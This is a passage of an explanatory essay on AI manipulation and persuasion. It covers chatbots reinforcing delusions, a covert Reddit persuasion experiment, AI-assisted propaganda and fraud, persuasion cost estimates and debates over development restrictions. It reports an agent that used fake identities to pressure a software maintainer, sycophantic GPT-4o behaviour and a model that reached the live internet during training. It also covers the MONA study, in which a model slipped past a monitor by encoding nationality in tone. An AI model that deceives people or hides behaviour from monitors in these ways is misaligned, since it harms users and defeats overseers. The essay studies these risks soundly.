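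Only some of the allegations concern manipulation. A chatbot that fails to direct a suicidal teenager to help is dangerous, but that failure isn't manipulation. The claims that a chatbot cultivated a romantic attachment, or confirmed a user's delusion when the user asked for reassurance, are much closer to describing manipulation.

### How a chatbot might strengthen a delusion

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, propose an explanation for the cases of delusion. They treat what a chatbot says as testimony, like a friend's account, and suggest that the chatbot's design affects how much weight the user gives it. The "dials" are features that developers can adjust, such as the chatbot's memory and its manner towards the user.

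An invented example shows how the weights would matter. Suppose a woman rates the chance that her colleagues are following her at 20 out of 100, and a chatbot's reply implies that it is 90. If she combines the two in proportion to their weights, her new belief is

(*w*₁ × 20 + *w*₂ × 90) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

where *w*₁ is the weight of her existing belief and *w*₂ the weight she gives the chatbot. With weights of 9 and 1, she moves to 27. If she trusts the chatbot three times as much, she moves to about 38. And if she hears the same reply ten times, giving each one a weight of 1 and counting it as fresh evidence, she reaches about 57. The mistake is that the chatbot is only repeating her own suspicion back to her, so the tenth reply contains no more evidence than the first.

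Memory could strengthen the effect by carrying a theme from one conversation to the next, so the user builds on it instead of starting afresh. As the chat history grows, a chatbot tends to adopt the user's language and point of view. Warmth could make its statements seem more trustworthy, and *Characterizing the spiral*, another article on possible mechanisms, suggests that feeling understood may draw people in regardless of what the chatbot is agreeing with. A chatbot that constantly agrees doesn't raise the doubts that a friend might.

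These are hypotheses, and the evidence is strongest for the role of agreement. Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that sycophantic replies make people surer that they are in the right, although the participants were discussing ordinary quarrels, not delusions. A warm tone made no detectable difference in the same experiments, which gives some reason to doubt the role of warmth. Morrin and colleagues also cite research in which people's willingness to take a chatbot's advice depended more on how intelligent they thought it was than on whether they thought it was conscious.

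The illness could also come first. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from other people and spend the night asking a chatbot to make sense of a world that has started to feel threatening. Many of the reported patients had a history of unstable moods, isolation, insomnia or a tendency to psychosis, and some were taking drugs that affect dopamine. Morrin and colleagues therefore think that in most cases the chatbot triggers, prolongs or shapes a delusion but is not its only cause.

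Delusions have also long drawn on new technology. A 1919 paper described patients who believed a machine was influencing them through invisible wires, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that later patients believed they were receiving personal messages from radio and television. Unlike a radio or television, a chatbot can reply to a delusion, remember it and help develop it.

Morrin and colleagues advise clinicians to record what happens when a patient stops using the chatbot for a while. In some cases the patient's belief weakens, which suggests that the conversations were helping to sustain it. In others it persists, which may mean that the conversations had activated an underlying vulnerability to psychosis.

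## Campaigns, fraud and autonomous agents: influence outside the laboratory

The people in these chat logs and case reports had chosen to talk to a chatbot. AI can also influence people who don't know they are dealing with it, such as someone reading an argument on a forum or answering a text message about a job. Good evidence about these cases is scarce, because researchers normally need people's consent to experiment on them, and propagandists and fraudsters don't publish their results.

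### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without telling anyone there. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply makes them reconsider.

The researchers described their method in a short abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a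 judge model chose one by knockout tournament. An account that looked like an ordinary user's then posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They ranked the personalised replies above those of 99% of the forum's regular commenters, and said no user had ever raised concerns that an AI was writing the replies.

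The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unworkable. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content.

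Few people outside the university accepted this defence. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were debating people. The university's ethics commission called the risks minimal and the findings important, but the lead researcher received a formal warning. Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed recommendations from the committee that reviewed the study. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The researchers decided not to publish their findings.

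The critics objected mostly to process harm. Someone who changed their mind about teachers' pay probably lost nothing, but a person who gave way to a supposed abuse survivor had deferred to invented experience.

### Why the Reddit results are weak evidence

The abstract was written while the experiment was still running, and no peer-reviewed paper followed. The researchers also didn't randomise its main comparison, between AI and people. The human figure is an average over whatever users posted, including remarks that took ten seconds to type, while each AI comment was selected from 16 drafts. The researchers checked whether the AI's speed in replying explained its success, and say it did not.

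The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because they were later deleted, which left 478. If people whom the AI failed to persuade were more likely to delete their posts, the published rates are too high. In the worst case, the AI would have earned no deltas on the discarded posts, and the rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%, assuming the deletions were spread evenly across the three groups. These rates are still above the human figure, so the deletions alone can't explain the AI's lead, but they could explain much of it.

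A delta is also an unusual measure of persuasion. People on this forum have asked strangers to argue with them, and can award a delta for a small concession. Nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later. Because some comments relied on invented life stories, we can't tell from the results how much of the effect came from the AI's arguments and how much came from lying about who was making them.

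The comparison between the three kinds of AI reply is sounder, because the researchers assigned those at random. Personalised replies did about as well as generic ones, which fits the small benefit of personalisation in the British trials. With so few posts, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Propaganda and fraud

AI companies can see some of what propagandists and fraudsters do with their products, and they publish reports on users they have banned. In June 2025, OpenAI described ten operations, including covert political campaigns that it linked to China, Russia, Iran and the Philippines. One network used ChatGPT to write both social media posts and the replies to them, so that the posts appeared to have an audience. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, told the American broadcaster NPR that these operations had not generally gained more engagement by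 using AI.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for clients. Claude wrote comments and decided whether an account should like, share or ignore other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

These reports count likes, replies and followers, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind. They also cover only the operations that a company caught on its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a propagandist who runs one on their own computer leaves nothing for the company to find. The known operations had little visible success, but more effective ones may have gone undetected.

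Fraud leaves a clearer record, because victims can say how much they lost. In one of the best-known cases, from early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. Most documented uses are more mundane. OpenAI described a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages offering high pay for trivial tasks such as liking posts. Anthropic found a bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000 users a month, that offered Claude to romance scammers to help them write emotionally convincing messages. The user count doesn't measure how many victims paid.

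In both cases the method of fraud was old, and AI mainly saved labour and removed the language barrier, so its contribution to losses is hard to isolate. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses to internet crime in 2024, a third more than the year before, but the total covers many kinds of crime and doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused. Potential victims use chatbots too, and OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them, although the company has an obvious interest in a favourable comparison.

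### When nobody asked for manipulation

Propaganda and fraud begin with a person who wants to deceive somebody, but an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser) might deceive people without anyone intending it to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that an agent being tested had used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, who refused.

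Nobody had asked for this, and the usual defences against misuse are aimed at users with bad intentions. A company can ban a scammer's account or train its model to refuse requests for fraudulent messages. Here the agent had only been given a technical problem, and one possible solution needed a person's approval. Agents doing ordinary office work will often be in that position, since they need people to approve payments, share passwords or sign off on changes.

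The incident is also relevant to Bostrom's argument that AI systems might manipulate people for their own ends. This agent didn't need a lasting goal of its own to influence someone, because trying to finish a task was enough. A developer could miss the problem by testing only whether a model manipulates people when told to, or when given a hidden persuasive goal as in the DeepMind studies.

A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, adds that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the agent took the maintainer for part of the exercise, the case is weaker evidence about its willingness to deceive a human being, though the maintainer would have received the same messages either way.

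### What it costs to persuade a voter

A propagandist has to reach people before persuading them, and reaching them costs money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. (Other accounts give the upper figure as $75.) The calculation behind both estimates is

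cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / chance that reaching them changes their mind

The chance came from survey experiments in which Americans either watched a video or talked to a version of Claude. Both immediately raised support for a policy on college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. The researchers used the later figure.

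For advertising, the researchers used a price of $50 per thousand YouTube views, or 5 cents each. People pay less attention to advertisements at home than in a paid survey, so they asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain and used the lowest answer, 1%. This reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one changed mind per 2,000 viewers. At 5 cents a view, changing one person's mind costs $100.

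For chatbots, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- Advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With about 5 cents of computing for each conversation, that comes to $3.68 each. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, the cost per persuaded voter is $74.
- The same kind of advertisement with an offer of $1 for taking part brought the cost down to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per persuaded voter.
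- Recruiting through Prolific, the survey site, cost $2.39 per conversation and $48 per persuaded voter.

The result depends most on the assumption that advertisements keep only 1% of their laboratory effect. The researchers made no such reduction to the chatbot's effect. The median expert estimate for advertisements was 14%, which would bring their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 1.4% to 2.1% of their laboratory effect, depending on how the campaign recruits people to chat.

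| Assumptions | Advertising | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $100 | $48–74 |
| Advertisements keep 14% of their effect | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both keep 14% | $7 | about $340–530 |
| As published, but at Google's own advertising prices | $5–16 | $48–74 |

People who choose to chat are presumably paying attention, which is some reason to treat the two differently. But Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less engaged than the survey participants, so the chatbot's effect should shrink as well. They acknowledge both problems and call the calculation a bounding exercise. The "persuaded voters" are people who came to support a policy, so none of these figures is the cost of winning a vote for a candidate.

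*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that four newer models, available in August 2025, raised support for the same college-fees policy by an average of 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for a campaign video of under a minute. If the lasting effect were also 50% larger, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $32 and $49. That would be a useful saving for a campaign, but replacing 1% with 14% changes the cost much more. The study measured opinions only immediately afterwards, and the conversations took far more of people's time than the video did.

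The researchers also concluded that chatbots are harder to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading one in 20 of them would change only 5,500 minds. The figures for Meta support this conclusion less clearly. Showing the paid invitation there to 130 million adults would persuade an estimated 57,000 people, while a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million would persuade 21,000. The two methods therefore persuade almost the same share of the people who see an advertisement. This is again because of the 1% assumption. At 14%, the YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000.

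### Whose attention, and who already has it

Simon thinks limits of this kind will hold back AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. He considers persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks it is harder to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He expects the same obstacles to limit helpful uses, such as persuading people to quit smoking.

The Meta advertisements support his point about attention. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of $1 to talk to a chatbot, only 102 typed anything. Trust is another obstacle for a campaign's chatbot. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* points out that participants knew they were talking to an AI in a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem neutral.

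The main reply is that this argument applies to outsiders who have to buy attention, while people already talk to chatbots every day. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users of the leading chatbots in March 2025. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, expect that AI will inevitably affect elections as chatbots replace search engines. Under the cost estimate's assumptions, getting people to talk accounts for almost all of the $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. If someone starts the conversation unprompted, the only cost is 5 cents of computing, or $1 per persuaded voter.

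Trust is also less of an obstacle here, because users have chosen the assistant and relied on it before. Settled opinions still protect people, but perhaps not on topics such as a local ballot measure or a new medicine, where they ask because they have no opinion yet.

A campaign can't use this attention directly, since it doesn't control the assistant. The company that runs the assistant could, as could a government with power over that company or somebody who tampers with the assistant. Chen and colleagues warn about tampering because people increasingly treat AI systems as authorities on politics. It has already happened in a crude form. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

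Users noticed that change within hours because the replies were so out of place. A slight lean towards one side in an assistant's answers about taxes or immigration would be much harder to notice. Each answer would probably have less effect than a conversation in which a chatbot sets out to persuade, and the effect of even those conversations mostly fades within months. But a daily user would keep encountering the same slant, which might stop the effect from fading.

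## The arguments for and against restricting manipulation during development

A developer who wants less manipulation can restrict what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, or what people may use it for. For the investment chatbot, the choices look like this:

| Target | What the developer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Makes the model a poor persuader, whatever its instructions | It may also explain the fund's real merits badly |
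| Tendency | Trains the model not to invent guarantees or deadlines, even if the broker's system prompt asks for them | Someone may find a way round the training |
| Use | Bans high-pressure selling and closes the accounts of brokers who do it | The model may manipulate people when no user has asked it to |

A model that is able to persuade people may not tend to do it. GPT-5.2, for instance, could change people's minds about conspiracy theories but mostly wouldn't argue for one when told to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced a test that measures only whether models try to persuade people of harmful things, not whether they succeed. In an example from *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed an instruction to persuade a user to join ISIS, using both sympathy and coercion.

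People who disagree about restrictions often have different targets in mind. After OpenAI stopped testing models for persuasion risk before release in April 2025, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive (Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He was concerned about models' ability to persuade, while OpenAI's plan in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dealt with their tendencies and use. The company would rely on its Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

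### Why act before release

Journalists and opponents can see a campaign's misleading advertisement and reply to it. Only the user sees a chatbot's misleading answer, and usually only the company has a record of it. Users can't be relied on to complain, because they rarely notice false claims. In Costello and colleagues' first conspiracy experiment, users' trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, often with false claims, and by 0.37 points when it argued against one. The pooled results of all four experiments slightly favoured the chatbots that argued against theories, so misleading people doesn't reliably lead to more trust, but in the first experiment it didn't reduce trust. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend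 less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

Scale is another reason to act early. A dishonest financial adviser has a limited number of clients, and other advisers make different mistakes. Everyone who uses a chatbot gets the same model, so its flaws influence all of them in the same direction. For example, an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter people reached ChatGPT's users within days.

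That update also shows that a developer's own reward signal, which only the developer can change, can contribute to the problem. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes gives a reason to expect more such cases, because industries such as digital advertising, worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, are likely to create demand for persuasive AI.

Developers can't recall a model's weights (the numbers set during training) after publishing them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into a model. This is a good reason to examine a model before release, but a weaker reason to rely on training against manipulation, since people could remove that safeguard.

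The people who judge whether a model is safe do much of their work before release, so safeguards that start at release come too late for them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong objectives could sway its own auditors. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends the worry to government, where an AI might convince an official that a longtime adviser was secretly undermining them. (Its author doubts that an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.)

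There is little direct evidence about how well overseers resist manipulation by AI systems. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes games of deception with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to withhold information if they were talking to an AI. The speaker calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting it. Wariness may therefore offer limited protection, although players in a game aren't trained auditors.

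All these arguments depend on the consequences of manipulation. The process harm that El-Sayed and colleagues describe is a separate reason to prevent it, even when nobody ends up worse off. This reason is convincing when someone believes a lie but is no worse off for it. It is less convincing when a user laughs off a guilt trip, because the chatbot hasn't taken away any of her control over the decision. At most, it has treated her with disrespect. A developer doesn't need to settle whether a failed attempt counts as a harm, though, since a model that keeps attempting guilt trips will probably succeed with someone.

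Companies also have commercial reasons to limit manipulation, since users who catch a chatbot lying may leave, and grieving families have sued. But these reasons mostly apply to manipulation that somebody notices and resents, and the most effective farewell tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments didn't put people off the app. Lawsuits have a similar limit, because a user who made a slightly worse investment on a chatbot's advice would struggle to prove the harm in court.

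Some developers accept the case for acting early. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to the severe risks it tests for. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the aim as staying ahead of emerging risks. A few months earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had argued in *Import AI 414* (2025) that persuasion beyond human ability was one of several once-academic worries that had already appeared in real products.

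### Modest effects, and persuasion that helps

Sceptics can answer that the measured effects are modest, mostly fade within months, and depend on getting people's attention first. OpenAI's framework covers only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". A change of opinion that wears off seems to be neither. Google does track manipulation, but argues that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself, so it advises against security measures that would substantially hold back innovation.

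But average effects can hide large changes. Among people who initially opposed a policy in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Someone who votes or transfers their savings while persuaded can't undo that when the effect fades. The experiments also tested only adult volunteers. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI's decision ignored the greater danger to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states.

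In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, makes the more ambitious reply that persuasion could be irreversible in practice, because the people who might stop it would be persuaded not to. He thinks this danger starts well below the "critical" level in OpenAI's first framework, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. No published trial has found a model close to the critical level, but his argument doesn't depend on models being that capable. The conspiracy experiments are better evidence against irreversibility at current levels of ability, because immediate corrections worked well in them.

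Small effects are therefore a good argument against measures that would deprive users of a lot, such as withholding a useful model because it argues well, but a poor argument against training a model not to fabricate evidence, which would deprive them of little.

A stronger objection to restricting ability is that persuasion can be useful. The skill that lets a chatbot promote a conspiracy theory also lets it talk people out of one, and Claude raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. It could also leave people better informed, if they can absorb what the AI tells them and if that information is more accurate than the advocacy it replaces. The accuracy condition may not be hard to meet, since much political advocacy is already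 selective or misleading.

Restricting a model's tendency to deceive avoids most of this downside. GPT-4o debunked conspiracy theories about as well when it had to argue truthfully as when it didn't. A broader restriction would have a larger downside. A rule against appeals to fear, for example, could prevent a chatbot from telling a smoker plainly what smoking does to the lungs.

### Where to draw the line, and whether to leave it to usage rules

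A restriction on manipulation needs a definition of it, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that there may often be "no bright line" between rational and manipulative persuasion. Its example is a persuader who selects the facts that support their case, as both good lawyers and dishonest salesmen do. In the DeepMind studies, experts and ordinary raters barely agreed about the hard cases. A model trained on labels like theirs might learn to avoid legitimate arguments.

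Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as a process that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the person's autonomy, whatever conclusion it promotes. This definition leaves some cases unclear, but it covers invented deadlines, fabricated studies and false identities. A developer can forbid these without forbidding the disputed tactics.

Under a rule that covers only clear cases, a model can still mislead people with true statements. Costello and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of conversations in which the chatbot promoting a theory had been most accurate. Belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, and by 5.1 in the third, where the chatbot was told to be truthful. The lack of an agreed definition therefore limits what a clear rule can achieve, but it doesn't justify permitting fabrication.

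Another proposal is to address manipulation only through usage rules. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously thought OpenAI's approach reasonable, because persuasion is harder to define than help with a chemical weapon and difficult to test before release. Usage rules also have an advantage over training, because a company enforcing them can check who holds an account. A model asked to write an appeal for an orphanage can't tell from the request alone whether the orphanage exists or the appeal is fraudulent.

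However, usage rules restrain only users. Nobody asked GPT-4o to flatter people, or the agent in AISI's tests to pressure a software maintainer with fake identities. The rules also depend on someone noticing a violation. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model in training 15 minutes after it reached the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An unauthorised connection is easy to recognise, but a conversation that leaves someone with a false belief may look like any other.

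The claim that manipulation is too difficult to test has also weakened. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), and it published its nine studies the following year. Those studies can't predict harm in ordinary life, but they show that a developer can compare a model's behaviour under different instructions before releasing it. Usage rules are still the better tool against deliberate fraud and propaganda on a company's own service, but they can't replace training when the manipulation comes from the model.

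### Who decides what a model will argue

A developer that restricts what a model may argue gains influence over public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, campaigns and governments might get better systems than anyone else. But even if everyone had the same access, the companies that build the systems could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If every leading model helped one side of a referendum write its case and refused to help the other, the contest would be unfair even though both sides could use the same models.

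A restriction gives the developer more power if it forbids conclusions than if it forbids methods. In the conspiracy trials, automated fact-checking classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that refused to argue for any of them would rarely have refused to argue for a true one. But some conspiracies are real, and a model trained to dismiss them all would fail someone who had discovered one. A rule against fabricating evidence would let the model argue for any of these theories as far as the facts allowed.

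Even a rule about methods can favour one side. When GPT-4o had to argue truthfully, it sometimes failed to argue for the theory it was given, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. That may be welcome when the theory is false, but favouring one side would be more contentious in elections. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in the American, Canadian and Polish trials, so a rule about accuracy would probably restrict them more. Voters might accept this if they trusted whoever judged the claims, but the judge could be another AI model chosen by the developer.

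Dropping the restriction wouldn't remove a developer's power over what its model argues, because the company also influences this when it chooses the training data, raters and rewards. Someone changed Grok's answers about South Africa by editing a system prompt, without relying on any policy on manipulation. If a developer publishes its rules, other people can at least object to them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the company's rules as a public framework for people to inspect and debate, but also says that the company's models don't yet follow them perfectly. Outsiders can therefore read the rule about political manipulation without knowing how well a model follows it.

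The concern about power is the hardest of these objections to answer. It is a strong argument against letting developers quietly decide which conclusions their models will support. It also supports narrow, public rules about methods of persuasion, which outsiders can check by asking a model to argue both sides of the same question.

### When other developers don't follow

Competition limits both the power of any one developer and what its restraint can achieve, because users can take a refused request to another model. When assigned a conspiracy theory to promote, GPT-5.2 attempted to do so in 21% of conversations, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 94% for Grok 4 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone planning a propaganda campaign at the time could have used one of the other three models.

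They could also train their own model. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made even relatively small models markedly more persuasive, although only in simulations. Google acknowledges that its recommended security levels would have limited social value unless the whole industry adopted them. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google may also consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already available, since its own release would then add little risk.

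That reasoning makes sense for one release, but it can lower standards if every company follows it. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements for the risks it still tracks if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any change and keep its safeguards "more protective". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this a race to the bottom.

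The objection is strongest for deliberate misuse, where the person choosing the model wants it to manipulate someone else. This is an argument for rules that bind every developer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that voluntary commitments "only go so far". The objection is much weaker when an assistant flatters or misleads its users without anyone intending it, because those users are better off if the developer fixes the problem, whatever its competitors do.

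### Restricting tendencies while measuring abilities

The evidence supports restricting tendencies more strongly than restricting abilities. Chatbots seem to persuade largely by supplying many factual claims, and people also use them to get facts. In the experiment with elite debaters, researchers reduced an AI's persuasiveness by making it write short, slow replies, but imposing the same limits on a product would weaken honest explanations as well as dishonest ones. By contrast, the instruction to argue truthfully weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories much more than its case against them.

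This comparison is based mainly on one kind of false belief, one model and one written instruction. Costello and colleagues call the instruction a proof of concept, not a robust safeguard against determined misuse. Whoever writes the system prompt can leave it out. GPT-5.2 is better evidence that a developer can build resistance into a model. But OpenAI hasn't shown which part of the model's training produced that resistance, and *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* warns that further training can remove such safeguards.

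Training that makes a model better at persuasion can also change how often it tries to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on harmless examples of persuasion, then measured how often the model tried to persuade people without being told to.

| Topic | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
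| Harmless matters of opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial claims | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful claims | 0% | 4% |

The original model usually gave several points of view, while the trained one often took a side and argued for it. The test counted attempts to persuade, without measuring whether anyone changed their mind, and a larger model might behave differently. Still, a company that trains a model to write better advertisements could also make it more willing to argue for conspiracy theories. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid special training in persuasion, and users would lose much less from this than from the removal of persuasive skill a model already has.

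A developer can also measure an ability without restricting it. Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI partly because it stopped tracking persuasion before persuasion became dangerous. Bogen similarly worries about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. A developer that measured ability could estimate how much damage to expect if its restrictions on tendency failed.

Tests of a model's ability to manipulate people matter most for the people who oversee it. A model with aims of its own might behave honestly throughout a test of whether it tends to manipulate, so its overseers would also need to know how easily it could change their minds.

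## How developers can reduce manipulation in training and test for it before release

A system that knew almost nothing about people would struggle to manipulate them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, safety researchers Kumar (DeepMind) and Garrabrant (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) argue that the field should work harder on building useful systems of this kind. They use "human models" to mean whatever a system learns about how people think and judge, including predictions of what people will approve of. They call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict people's mistakes can help people avoid them or exploit them, so a small error in building a system meant to help could produce one that manipulates.

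Kumar and Garrabrant also think human models make a system harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and engineers review the plans. A plan that looks good to the engineers probably is good if the system has learned only about transport. But if it has also learned what engineers approve of, it may have fitted the plan to their judgement, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. Leaving out human models wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because engineers who keep rejecting and rebuilding the system may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see.

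Such a system would be much less useful. Someone would have to define every task exactly, without relying on the system to work out what people want. Even a transport planner needs some idea of how passengers behave. People also couldn't closely supervise the system's reasoning, because a system trained to satisfy its supervisors would learn about them. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim their case is decisive.

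The proposal comes too late for chatbots, because they learn from an enormous collection of human writing. A developer can still limit what a chatbot knows about each user, for instance by switching off its memory, but users would then have to explain their circumstances in every conversation. The benefit is also uncertain. Personal information added little to a chatbot's effect in the British opinion trials, but those trials didn't test months of stored conversations.

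### Changing what the reward counts

In post-training, a developer can give less weight to users' ratings, or to measures of engagement such as time spent chatting. In an invented example, the investment chatbot's reward combines the user's rating with a score from an expert who checks the answer:

reward = *w* × user's rating + (1 − *w*) × expert's score

Suppose the user rates an honest description of the fund 0.7 and the expert rates it 0.8, while an answer that invents a government guarantee gets 0.9 from the user and 0.3 from the expert. With equal weights, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the false one 0.6. The false answer scores higher only if *w*, the weight on the user's rating, is above about 0.71. But if the expert also believes the guarantee and rates both answers 0.8, the false answer scores higher at any *w* above zero. Reducing the weight on user ratings therefore helps only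 to the extent that the assessment replacing them detects false claims.

Evidence from real products is limited. The GPT-4o update suggests that adding users' ratings can make a model sycophantic, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. Anthropic's reward model scored disempowering answers neither higher nor lower than others. Developers who ignore ratings also lose information, since the user may be the only person who knows whether the advice worked.

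Another option is to subtract a penalty from the model's reward whenever an automated detector finds flattery or a manipulative cue. The penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, has to exceed what the tactic gains. If false urgency raises the user's rating by 0.2 and the detector catches it half the time, the penalty must be more than 0.4. If the detector catches an equally effective but subtler version only one time in 20, the penalty must be more than 4. A penalty between 0.4 and 4 would discourage the crude version, but the subtle one would still raise the model's reward. This could explain why filtering out harmful conversations led some of Williams and colleagues' models to subtler tactics. A very large penalty would also teach the model to avoid honest messages that the detector wrongly flags.

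In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show how a model can keep using something it is penalised for mentioning. They trained a small version of Google's Gemini to process invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

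The trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than it could have without knowing nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with the same income and expenses. A chatbot could similarly learn to alarm users through emphasis and tone, without using any phrase on a list of cues.

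The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it. They suspect the original model was already disinclined to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can miss a behaviour, but it doesn't show that penalties cause models to hide behaviour.

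### Written principles and refusals

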